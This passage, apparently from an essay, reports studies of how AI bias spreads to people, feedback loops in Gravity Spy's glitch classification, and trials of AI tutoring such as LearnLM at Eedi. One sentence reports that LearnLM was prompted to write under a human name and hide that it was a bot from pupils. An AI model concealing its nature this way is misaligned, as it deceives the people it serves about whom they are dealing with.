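Theory also gives some reason to expect this result. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which concerns the loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output, draws on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish. They considered a chain of learners who each combine the previous learner's output with their own expectations by the rules of probability. Over time, the chain settles on the expectations the learners started with. If people tend to see faces as slightly sad at a glance, a chain of such people should stay around that tendency. Glickman and Sharot offer a similar explanation, that the people in the middle probably already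 had about the same bias as the answers they saw.

But people can amplify bias without a machine learning from them, at least when they see a skewed selection of opinions. *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023) reports two large experiments in which people influenced one another through a network. Bias grew less when the algorithm that chose what they saw showed them a sample closer to the wider population's views. The null result with the faces therefore applies to one kind of chain, in which each person saw a fair sample of other people's answers.

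### What the word "AI" adds

The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, and participants also knew the network's answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot separated these two influences by swapping the labels. One new group of 50 saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant, while another group of 50 saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

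| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Initial answers of "more sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No clear change (average 51.5%) |

The label strongly affected whether people took advice. They changed their answers in about a third of their disagreements with a supposed AI, whether the advice came from the network or from people. The label's effect on their initial answers was less clear. Bias rose faster over the six blocks when participants believed they were dealing with an AI, but only the actual source of the answers made a reliable difference to the average bias across all the blocks. A biased network can evidently shift people's judgement even when they don't know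 it is a network, although the shift was largest when they did know.

The wording may account for part of the effect. The researchers described the AI as "trained to perform the task", and the person only as another participant who had already done it. People may have deferred to the AI because it was trained rather than because it was a machine, and the experiment had no group that believed it was hearing from a trained human expert.

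An AI can keep influencing people after they have seen it fail. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose to take one box or two in each of five rounds, while an AI predicted their choice. After each round they learned the AI's prediction and their winnings. When the AI predicted "two boxes" every time, fewer and fewer people took only one, even though many had seen the prediction fail. The paper treats this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But in the standard version of this puzzle, someone who takes one box wins nothing if the prediction was two, so some participants may simply have learned which choice won them more.

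### Accurate advice, and bias in judging people

The faces experiment used a biased machine, so on its own it cannot show whether people learn only errors. In another experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Glickman and Sharot wrote three simple programs that also gave estimates. One was always correct, and another was too high by 25 points on average. The third program's errors were about as large as the second's but went in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer.

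After 30 rounds with each program, the accurate one had reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5, and the biased one had raised their lean to the right from 0.6 points to 2.7. The program with scattered errors had no reliable effect on either measure, so a consistent error seems to spread more easily than an inconsistent one of the same size. The changes grew with more practice. In follow-up experiments where each person used one program for five blocks, the accurate program reduced people's error by 3.6 points, and the biased one shifted their estimates by 5 points, about a fifth of the program's bias.

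Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them much more than the biased one, but the two influences were equal by the researchers' two measures. The improvement with the accurate program may not have come from imitation, since people may have used the correct answers as feedback and learned to see the dots better.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an everyday program that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men, although men of any race make up about 44% of financial managers in the United States. The researchers then repeatedly asked 100 people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Each set contained a man and a woman from each of three groups, White, Asian and Black.

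Half the participants then saw the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, while the others saw abstract patterns. Those who saw the images chose White men 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards, while the comparison group went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Seeing the images made a difference, but the experiment does not isolate the role of AI, because no group saw ordinary photographs in which 85% of the managers were White men. Such photographs might have had the same effect.

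Other researchers have since found similar effects on how people judge strangers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose words to describe the character of men and women from their photographs. On their own, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. This tendency grew when a supposed AI recommended stereotypical traits and reversed when it recommended the opposite.

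In a replication with 191 people, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotypical recommendations but 29% of the bias in recommendations that went against the stereotype. A machine that reinforces a common prejudice may therefore change people more than one that challenges it equally strongly. However, participants could see the recommendations while they chose, so these figures measure how much people followed advice, and the effect may have stopped once the advice did.

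In hiring, too, participants who worked with a moderately biased AI system matched its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) explains that the team used AI-written résumés and simulated the AI's recommendations, with rates of bias based on its earlier study of three real systems. This let the researchers control the bias precisely. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, said that real hiring data is almost impossible to access.

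### After the machine is switched off

Participants in the faces experiment answered before seeing the network's answer for each array, but they kept seeing its answers until the experiment ended. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. A stricter test of whether people have internalised the change would be to remove the network and test them again.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed the patient by which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same 60-to-40 mixture of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants diagnosed 25 more samples alone.

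Their last experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had the AI's help. The figures below are the error rates on the mixture that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that it could make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

People who had worked with the AI without a warning made four times as many of its characteristic errors as people who had never used it, on a task that most could do well alone. Those who had used the AI also showed its bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never labelled. They had apparently learned something like its rule, not only its answers to particular pictures. The session took about 13 minutes on average, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

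Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings help prevent people from acquiring the bias, but their evidence is mixed. In the last experiment, the warned group's error rate of 15% was not reliably different from either the 6% of the group that had no AI or the 24% of the unwarned group. An earlier experiment with 198 people found a wider gap between warned and unwarned groups. After the AI was switched off, error rates were 13% to 14% with a warning and 24% to 31% without one, depending on whether the AI tended to miss the disease or to report it where it was absent.

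Knowing how often a machine is wrong may not be enough to keep people from following its mistakes. In the first of the three experiments, people who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They had noticed its mistakes and still followed many of them. In all three experiments, people who trusted medical AI more tended to accept more of its bad advice, though they answered the question about trust only after the task.

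### What further rounds might do

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect" in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their experiment went round the loop only once, from people to a network to other people. They did not train a new network on the answers of the people whose judgments had changed, which is the step that would let the errors keep growing.

In the earlier illustration, where s is 0.075, labels that are 53% "more sad" produce a model that answers that way 66% of the time. With the same s, labels that are 56.3% "more sad", the average among people who had seen the network's answers, would produce a model at about 80%, and labels at 61.4% would produce one at about 94%. These projections assume, without experimental support, that everything else stays the same and that people keep following an increasingly lopsided machine.

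Taori and Hashimoto prove that repeated retraining need not run away. Suppose that each round adds m labels from people and k from the current model, and that a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than a small amount δ, which does not grow as the data set does. The total amplification, over any number of rounds, then cannot exceed

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is twice δ if half the new labels come from people, and ten times δ if only a tenth do. The proof also assumes that people keep labelling exactly as they did before the model existed. The faces experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because once people have picked up a machine's bias, their labels no longer bring the data back towards its original state.

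People can also make the models in a loop better. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) considers a firm that repeatedly trains a model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. If people improve on the model's suggestions, the next model learns from better decisions, but if they make the suggestions worse, the models deteriorate. The process reaches a stable point when people's decisions are as good as the suggestions and the next model has nothing new to learn. There may be several stable points, some much worse than others, and a firm that does not know the correct answers cannot tell which one it has reached.

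To estimate where a real loop would settle, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people to solve packing puzzles. Each puzzle had 18 items with different weights and values, and participants tried to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. People who saw poor suggestions, worth 72% of the best possible value, reached 89%. Those who saw suggestions worth 92% reached just under 93%, an improvement too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers infer that the loop would climb to about 92% and stop, slightly above the 91% that people reached without help.

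They did not retrain a model on these answers either, and their models had learned from perfect solutions rather than from people's. The contrast with the faces is still informative, because the screen showed the values of both the participant's solution and the machine's, so anyone could check which was better, whereas an array of faces disappears after half a second. Even so, some people submitted a worse solution than the one the machine had offered.

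Experiments that run for many rounds have mostly left people out. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on text from the one before. The trait usually stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew in only 12. Growth was also fragile. In one case, a trait became stronger when the first model learned from 24 examples but almost vanished when it learned from 26.

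The exception was preference training, where traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each model continued from the previous one and the training treated the latest model's replies as preferred. The growth mostly stopped when every round started from the original model. Roe and colleagues simulated users who always prefer the newest model's style, but real users may well tire of it. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) also simulated user feedback over repeated retraining and found that one of its two measures of bias rose while the other fell.

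Evidence from outside the laboratory is similarly mixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues from a mathematical model that a feedback loop and too much trust in AI can together lock a whole population into false beliefs. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it found some loss of variety in the concepts discussed when new model versions came out. Its conclusion calls this partial support for the hypothesis. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept more of it.

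*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Those forecasters could not have learned their errors from ChatGPT, so the paper concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it should have held steady or risen if forecasters had begun to absorb the models' errors. This gives no sign that people moved closer to the machines, but it does not prove that they moved away, because the questions may also have changed.

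## A project in which volunteers and a classifier train each other

Gravity Spy, a direct loop in which volunteers and a classifier sort the noise recorded by gravitational-wave detectors, has been running since October 2016. Most experiments on learning loops stop after one round or leave people out. The Gravity Spy team has also published frank accounts of what went wrong.

### Glitches and the people who sort them

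Gravitational waves are faint distortions of space that come from events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO, with observatories in Washington State and Louisiana, detects them with lasers that run along four-kilometre arms. The instruments have to register changes in length of about a thousandth of the width of a proton, so they can also pick up thunder, ground motion or a faulty component. These bursts of noise, called glitches, can hide a real signal or be mistaken for one. *Gravity Spy*, a review of the project's first years by Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), reports that by spring 2020 the project had collected more than 1.4 million glitches, about one for every minute of observing, while the detectors had recorded roughly 100 events in space.

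Physicists sort glitches by appearance because those that look alike often have the same cause, which the physicists may be able to repair. Software turns each glitch into a spectrogram, with time running across, frequency running up and colour showing signal strength. A "Blip" looks like a narrow teardrop, and a "Whistle" like a V or a W. The differences between some classes are hard to put into words, so people learn them mainly from examples. The volunteers work on Zooniverse, a website that hosts hundreds of such projects.

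### One image's route through the system

Suppose a glitch occurs in Louisiana. Software notices the burst and draws it at four timescales, from half a second to four seconds. The classifier then gives every class a score, say 0.92 for Blip, 0.05 for Whistle and 0.03 for everything else. In the design that Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues (2016) described in an earlier paper, also called *Gravity Spy*, this score decides who sees the image. Newcomers start at Level 1 with images that the classifier has scored at about 0.9 or more for Blip or Whistle. Less certain images go to more experienced volunteers. The levels looked like this when the project opened:

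| Level | Choices, including "None of the above" | Classes added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Blip, Whistle |
| 2 | 6 | Koi Fish, Power Line, Violin Mode |
| 3 | 10 | Chirp, Low Frequency Burst, No Glitch, Scattered Light |
| 4 | 20 | Ten more, such as Helix and Paired Doves |

The newcomer picks a class for each image without seeing the score. At first, 40% of the images are gold-standard items, and this share falls as the newcomer gets them right. After each gold-standard item, the site tells the newcomer what the experts chose. It gives no such feedback on ordinary images, because nobody has settled their labels yet.

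Promotion depends on the gold-standard items. For each class, the system divides the number a volunteer has labelled correctly by the number they have seen, so someone who recognises 18 of 20 Whistles scores 0.9 for Whistle. A volunteer moves up only when their score for every class passes that class's threshold, so a high score for Blip does not make up for a low score for Whistle.

The system also keeps a record of which classes each volunteer tends to confuse, and uses it to turn several people's votes into a probability for each class. It then combines this with the classifier's score:

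Combined probability = (volunteers' probability + classifier's probability) / 2

If the votes put the glitch at 98% Whistle and 1% Blip, the combined figures are 51.5% for Whistle and 46.5% for Blip. Neither reaches a threshold of 90%, so the image needs more votes. The combined figures then replace the classifier's original scores, so further votes for Whistle can outweigh its mistake. If people still cannot settle the label, the image moves to a higher level.

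An image that passes the threshold leaves the queue and joins the training set. The 2016 plan was to retrain the classifier after every 100 such images. The 2023 review reports that retraining took much longer than planned and was still not fully automatic, partly because the volunteers' labels contained errors and rare classes had too few examples. The classifier has learned from the volunteers' daily labels in a few large steps, and its training set grew from 7,718 glitches in 20 classes to 9,631 in 23 over three observing runs.

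The team also dropped a plan to judge volunteers by the classifier's labels. Experts have time to label only a limited number of gold-standard images, and the plan was to supplement these with images that the classifier scored very highly. But the classifier was occasionally very confident and wrong, so a volunteer who correctly disagreed with it would have lost marks and might have missed promotion. Accurate annotators suffer in much the same way when a project pays for agreement with a mistaken majority. For the same reason, the team never used a statistical model that would have estimated each volunteer's ability and each image's class together, although a simulation suggested that it would need fewer labels.

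### Learning with help, for people and machines

The levels follow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, which contains the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Learners gain little from repeating what they can already do or from failing at something far beyond them. Telling a Blip from a Whistle is within most newcomers' zone if they have a few examples to look at, but choosing among 20 classes may not be.

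Østerlund and colleagues apply the same idea to the classifier. It can sort some glitches without help and others only with volunteers' labels, and it cannot sort a class that nobody has yet defined. As volunteers supply labels, the classifier can sort more glitches without help. Volunteers and the classifier can therefore each help with tasks that the other cannot yet do alone.

The parallel is useful for dividing up the work, but it fits the classifier less well than it fits the volunteer. A person in the zone starts with clear cases and works towards doubtful ones, but the classifier gains most from the doubtful ones. Gravity Spy handles this difference by giving clear images to newcomers, who mainly check the classifier's work, and doubtful images to experienced volunteers, who extend it.

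### What the field experiment measured

In *Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training* (2019), Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues tested the levels on people who joined between 30 October and 19 December 2016. The site randomly assigned newcomers either to the levels or to a version that showed the full list of classes from the start, as most Zooniverse projects do. The analysis covers 386 people, 246 with the levels and 140 without.

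| Measure | With levels | All classes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold-standard items, all levels | 90% (115 people) | 54% (46 people) |
| Accuracy on gold-standard items, full list of classes | 56% (15 people) | 46% (45 people) |
| Average number of images labelled | 228 | 121 |
| Average number of sessions | 2.5 | 2 |
| Never labelled an image | 10% | 29% |

The figures of 90% and 54% are not directly comparable, because most people in the group with levels never got beyond the early ones, where the choice is easier. Someone guessing at random among three answers is right a third of the time, but among 20 answers only 5% of the time. When both groups chose from the full list, the gap was 10 points instead of 36. (The paper's abstract and table give 90% and 54%, but its main text gives 95% and 60%.)

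Even the 10 points may be partly due to selection. Of the 222 people who began labelling at Level 1, only 30 reached Level 4, and the comparison uses the 15 of them who then happened to see gold-standard items there. These 15 had already earned three promotions, while the other group of 45 had not been filtered this way and included many who would never have reached Level 4. The trained volunteers had also had more practice by then. The experiment provides some evidence that the levels improve accuracy, but does not establish by how much.

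The results on participation are stronger, since they don't depend on scoring everyone on equally hard classes. But the averages can be misleading, because a few enthusiasts do most of the work on Gravity Spy. The average volunteer labels 235 images before leaving, while the median volunteer labels two. An image with three possible answers also takes less effort than one with 20, so labeling 228 images may not be nearly twice the work.

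The levels probably helped more than the results show, because the site did not log people who left during the tutorial. The comparison group had a longer tutorial, which covered every class at once, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that more people dropped out during it, leaving a more determined group. Eighteen people in the comparison group also chose to go down to Level 1, where they received some of the training they were supposed to go without.

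People with levels met the classes gradually and also had their images picked by a classifier, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which mattered more. A third group, with the same levels but images chosen by experts, would have helped to separate the two effects. If that group had done just as well, the classifier would still have had a practical advantage, because it finds practice images among glitches that need labels anyway. Beginners then do useful work from their first session, and no expert has to prepare a course.

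### Keeping the classifier's answer out of sight

Østerlund and colleagues stress that volunteers never see the classifier's label. Volunteers therefore can't simply accept its suggestion, and their votes are a real check on it. Jackson and colleagues cite a related study in which volunteers and the classifier agreed on 91% of glitches. That figure would be much harder to interpret if the volunteers had seen the classifier's answer first. The two were still not fully independent, since both had learned from labels by the same experts.

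The classifier's answer is also partly visible to volunteers. A newcomer at Level 1, offered only Blip, Whistle and "None of the above", can guess that the image is probably one of the two named classes. "None of the above" matters most at this level, because without it a volunteer would have to agree with the classifier that the image was one of the two, even when it was neither.

Hiding the classifier's score may deprive volunteers of feedback that Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues thought could improve their performance. They also worried that showing the score would discourage volunteers who disagreed with it, or make them feel unnecessary, and proposed an experiment to find out. The 2016 field experiment did not test this, because neither group saw the classifier's answers. The case for hiding them rests on evidence from other research, such as Vicente and Matute's finding that people kept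 making a simulated AI's characteristic errors after it was switched off.

### The Whistles that were not Whistles

The start of LIGO's fourth observing run, in 2023, was a serious test of the design. Volunteers noticed that many of the glitches classified as "Whistle" were something else, and the science team soon confirmed it. Real Whistles had almost disappeared after changes to the detectors, and the classifier was giving that label, with high confidence, to a new kind of glitch.

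Whistle is one of the two classes that newcomers learn first, so the classifier was now filling Level 1 with bad examples. Østerlund and colleagues report that even novices had little trouble telling the new glitches from real Whistles. They had pictures of real Whistles for comparison and a way to reject both class names. If they had seen the label "Whistle" on each image, some would probably have learned the mistake and voted for it, which would have added the misnamed images to the training set. The team considered replacing Whistle as a beginners' class while it retrained the classifier.

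The classifier once had its own "None of the above" class. The team removed it during the third observing run because its images had little in common and some resembled known classes, which made it harder for the model to tell the classes apart. The team hoped that a new kind of glitch could then be identified by its low score for every class, but the false Whistles had high scores. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) calls this overconfidence a known problem and warns that the scores may be unreliable for glitches at the Virgo detector in Italy, some of which have no counterpart at LIGO.

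### How a new class enters the training set

When volunteers find glitches that fit no class, they collect them and discuss them on the project's forum. A tool called Similarity Search finds images similar to a given one in the whole data set, so volunteers don't have to wait for more examples. They then submit a proposal with a name, a description, a typical example and their collection. A LIGO scientist decides whether the class is real and useful. If so, volunteers can choose it when they classify glitches, and the collection provides the classifier's first training examples of that class. By 2023 volunteers had drafted more than 30 proposals.

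Similarity Search gives the machine some influence over what counts as a class, because it determines which candidates people look at. Volunteers still choose which candidates to keep, and they sometimes find a class without it. *Gravity Spy* (Crowston, 2017), a short account of the project's early months, credits a volunteer called EcceruElme with first identifying Paired Doves. The class was important to LIGO because it resembles the signal from two merging objects.

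The best evidence that volunteers can define a class as well as experts comes from a glitch that volunteers and LIGO scientists identified independently, at about the same time, during the third observing run. The volunteers called it Crown, and the scientists called it Fast Scattering. The team trained the classifier once on the volunteers' examples and once on the scientists', and the results were comparable.

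*Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) describes two proposals that ended differently. In May 2019, volunteers proposed a class called Vibration, with three possible subclasses. The classifier had been labelling most examples as Scattered Light or Scratchy. Mackenzie and colleagues checked the Louisiana examples against microphone records and found that 90% coincided with thunderstorms. They accepted Vibration as a single class because glitches from the different subclasses often occurred within seconds of one another. The volunteers could not have seen this pattern because they knew only the date of each glitch.

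The other proposal, Photon Calibrator Meadow, described glitches that look like a field of small flames. Volunteers read LIGO's public logs and correctly suspected a fault in the system that calibrates the detector. Nearly all the examples came from less than an hour on 18 August 2024, and the glitch stopped once LIGO fixed the fault. The project decided not to add the class for now, because an extra choice that would almost never be correct could confuse both the volunteers and the classifier.

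Volunteers can thus be right about a glitch without changing what the classifier learns, because experts control those changes. According to the 2023 review, volunteers can wait many months for an answer to a proposal because reviewers have other work and students who help with reviews move on. Some volunteer moderators know as much about the detectors as members of the science team but cannot access LIGO's password-protected records.

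### When an app shows its suggestion first

Østerlund and colleagues mention iNaturalist among the many citizen-science projects that now use AI. People use its website and app to record wildlife. When someone uploads a photograph, a classifier lists likely species. The person can accept one, enter another name, or choose a broader group such as "beetles". Other users then confirm or correct the identification, and the identified photographs help train later versions of the classifier. This is also a direct loop, but people can see the classifier's answer before they give their own.

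The app has good reasons to show the classifier's suggestion. No newcomer could work through a menu of tens of thousands of species, and many users mainly want to know what they have found. A correct suggestion can also teach them something. But showing it causes a problem when the user's identification also has to serve as an independent check on the classifier.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a classifier correctly identifies 90 of 100 photographs of two similar beetles. A user working alone would get 80 right, with errors unrelated to the classifier's. If the app shows the classifier's suggestion, the user accepts it without checking half the time and otherwise decides alone.

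| Out of 100 photographs | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| User is correct | 80 | 85 |
| User agrees with the classifier | 74 | 87 |
| User repeats one of the classifier's 10 errors | 2 | 6 |
| User corrects one of the classifier's 10 errors | 8 | 4 |

The suggestion makes the user's beetle records more accurate overall. But it triples the number of classifier errors that the user repeats, and those errors go back into the training data as human identifications. Agreement rises by 13 points while accuracy rises by only 5, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would overestimate the improvement. A second user who sees the first identification may also copy it.

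Whether real users behave like this depends on how often they check suggestions, and experienced naturalists probably correct many that beginners accept. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated many of a simulated AI's errors, but they were diagnosing an invented disease, and people identifying beetles may behave differently. An app could ask some users to name the species before it shows a suggestion, and train its classifier only on those answers. This would keep out errors that people accept on the spot, but not errors they had learned from earlier suggestions, which is how participants in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment came to share a network's bias.

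### What remains for volunteers as the classifier improves

In Gravity Spy's early days, the classifier depended on volunteers for almost everything. By 2024, Østerlund and colleagues were reconsidering whether people should label every glitch. LIGO scientists often need an answer almost immediately, and many already relied on the classifier's labels instead of waiting for the volunteers.

Wu, Zevin and colleagues (*Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy*, 2024) built a new classifier for the fourth observing run. The old model combined the four timescales into one small image. The new one processes each separately and learns how much weight to give it, so a half-second view can count most for a Blip and a four-second view for a glitch that repeats. On data from the third run, the new model was 94.1% accurate, compared with 90.6% for the old model trained on the same images. The largest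 gains were in classes that the old model classified poorly. Accuracy rose from 77% to 93% on Repeating Blips, and from 52% to 74% on Wandering Line, which had only 25 training examples.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model less certain of itself. During training they replaced each label with a softer one:

Softened label = (1 − β) × original label + β × an equal share for every class

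The best value of β was 0.3. With 23 classes, this gives the labelled class a target probability of about 71% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes, so the model is penalized less for giving a low probability to a label that may be wrong. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 6 percentage points, down from 9 for the old model, but both models were still overconfident.

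The 94.1% comes from fairly clear cases. Wu and colleagues kept only glitches on which the earlier classifier and the volunteers were each more than 90% confident, which was 84.5% of the data. The new model therefore learned partly from the earlier classifier's labels, with the volunteers checking them. The filter removed many wrong labels, but it also removed images on which the volunteers and the classifier disagreed, where volunteers have the most to teach. The test images passed through the same filter, so if the new model repeated an error that the volunteers and the earlier classifier shared, that answer would count as correct.

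People seem less likely to be replaced at finding new classes, though machines can do some of this work too. In *Analysis of LIGO glitches*, Ferreira, González and Salas (2025) grouped 13,500 glitches from Louisiana by similarity, without using labels. They found three large groups and linked two of them to ground motion. But the third group contained Blips, Koi Fish, Tomtes and other classes that volunteers routinely tell apart, and the researchers used Gravity Spy's names to describe it. They also took the same number of glitches from each month, which they note may make the method less sensitive to kinds that appear only briefly. Volunteers found one such class, Photon Calibrator Meadow, even though it lasted less than an hour.

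The project has been moving its volunteers towards harder questions for several years. An extension called Gravity Spy 2.0 asks them to look for the causes of glitches. Each LIGO detector has more than 200,000 extra data channels, which record things like ground movement, weather and the state of the equipment. Volunteers begin by comparing a glitch with pictures from three of these channels. The project plans for them to move on to collections of glitches that may share a cause, and then to trace that cause through the detector.

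By August 2025 Gravity Spy had about 37,000 volunteers, most of whom sorted glitches into known classes while a few searched for new ones. The fourth observing run has since ended. The project announced on Zooniverse's *Gravity Spy* page that another short run would probably start in summer 2026, before a long break for work on the detectors. It also said that it would retire many glitches and leave the ones whose labels were less certain.

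That makes better use of experienced volunteers, but it could make learning harder for newcomers, who learn to recognise a Blip from the easy images that the classifier no longer needs help with. The project could keep some of these images purely for practice, but work on them would not contribute to the science, and Jackson and colleagues saw it as a strength of the design that beginners contribute while they learn.

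## What people learn from machine tutors and game programs

Gravity Spy's classifier teaches newcomers only by choosing the images they practise on. A tutoring chatbot also asks questions, points out mistakes and, unless its developers prevent it, gives the answer. A copied answer looks the same as one the pupil worked out, so to find out what pupils learned, researchers have to test them without the chatbot or with a different question.

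### From a teacher's judgement to a pupil's hint

A chatbot with ordinary preference training tends to make a poor tutor. Raters reward replies that seem helpful, and a complete solution seems very helpful to a student with homework due the next day. Google has published detailed accounts of its attempts to change this with LearnLM, a version of its Gemini language model adapted for teaching.

Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, began by drawing rules for a machine tutor from workshops and interviews with learners and educators. The educators wanted a tutor that would not give solutions away too early, would notice when someone was struggling, and would ask questions to find out what the learner understood. Learners also wanted the tutor to hold back, because they took pride in doing things themselves.

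A rule like this does not specify how early is too early, so the model also needed examples. The team paid educators and learners to hold lessons by text chat, and trained the first models to reproduce the educators' messages. It stopped using these chats after two models because their quality varied, they included remarks such as "looks like our time is up", and people tutored in ways that did not suit a machine.

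Later models learned partly from a small set of conversations that teachers had helped to write. Each conversation demonstrated specific behaviours, such as changing the level of an explanation after a learner's reply. Language models generated other conversations by playing both tutor and learner. The teachers' examples mostly improved LearnLM's manner, including when to encourage and when to pause, while the machine-written ones helped it to identify and correct mistakes. LearnLM therefore imitated how teachers thought a tutor should behave more than how they taught in recorded lessons.

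By the end of 2024 Google had added preference training. Google's LearnLM Team (2024) explains in *LearnLM* that no single definition of good teaching suited every age, subject and culture. Each training conversation therefore began with its own instruction, like one a school or software company might write, and raters judged how closely the model's replies followed it. Training on those judgements improved the model much more than training on example conversations alone. The team does not say whether these raters were teachers. Experienced tutors tested the finished model against its competitors and generally preferred it, but this comparison was not part of the training.

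Suppose LearnLM is instructed not to reveal the answer, and a pupil has written that 2x − 10x = 8x. LearnLM generates one reply that gives the result as −8x and another that asks where you end up if you start at 2 and go down by 10. The rater prefers the question. After many judgements like this, the reward model scores questions above answers, and LearnLM learns to ask questions, even for problems about fractions or triangles that no rater saw.

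Pupils encounter machine tutors on platforms such as Eedi, which British schools use for mathematics. When a pupil chooses a wrong answer, Eedi sends LearnLM the question, the answer and the misunderstanding that usually leads to that answer. In its prompt, Eedi tells LearnLM to ask short questions that help pupils find their own mistakes, and gives examples of good ones. In one exchange, LearnLM drafted a message telling the pupil that they were nearly there and asking them to work out 2x − 10x. A human tutor deleted an emoji from the message before sending it.

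### The same question and the next topic

That tutor took part in a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, which the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The trial ran for seven weeks in five schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of them received a written hint and 74 received tutoring by chat. The platform randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message. The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later audit found five factual errors in the drafts.

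| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the same question, second try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| None needed (right first time) | – | 69.0% |

The middle column is weak evidence of learning. The pupils had already ruled out one of four options and had just discussed the question with a tutor, so some may have picked the answer that the conversation pointed to. Questions on the next topic are a better test because they build on the previous topic but require something new. On these, human tutoring's lead over a written hint shrank from 26 points to 4.5, and LearnLM's from 28 to 10, so much of the immediate success was apparently specific to the question discussed.

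LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial provides no evidence about lasting effects, because pupils reached the next topic on the same day, or about LearnLM working alone, because a qualified teacher had checked everything it sent.

At Eedi, LearnLM wrote under a human name, as its prompt instructed, and a person approved its messages. The prompt also instructed it to hide that it was a bot. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but not in which sessions. At the scheduling start-up Julie Desk, by contrast, people had done a program's job behind the scenes.

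The tutors seem to have learned from LearnLM too. Three of the five interviewed said that checking its drafts had given them new ideas about teaching. One used to try to identify each pupil's misunderstanding herself, and noticed that LearnLM asked pupils why they chose their answer. Another compared the experience to watching a colleague teach. These are the tutors' own impressions. If they did change their methods, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage, because the same tutors also taught the sessions without it.

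Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, ran a larger trial of a Stanford tool of the same name, which shows suggestions only to the tutor. Its design draws on experienced teachers' explanations of their own reasoning. They randomly gave the tool to 388 of 783 online tutors, who together taught 1,013 American pupils. Pupils whose tutor had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points with tutors whom their company had rated poorly. In their messages, tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise.

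Wang and colleagues measured these habits with classifiers trained on labels that GPT-4 had suggested and people had corrected, so GPT-4 influenced what counted as good teaching. The comparison also covers only the weeks in which tutors had the tool, so it does not show whether they would keep asking such questions without it. The researchers had planned to use a year-end mathematics test as their main measure, but pupils moved too often between tutors with and without the tool. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise test scores by only 0.024 standard deviations.

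### When practice scores rise and exam scores fall

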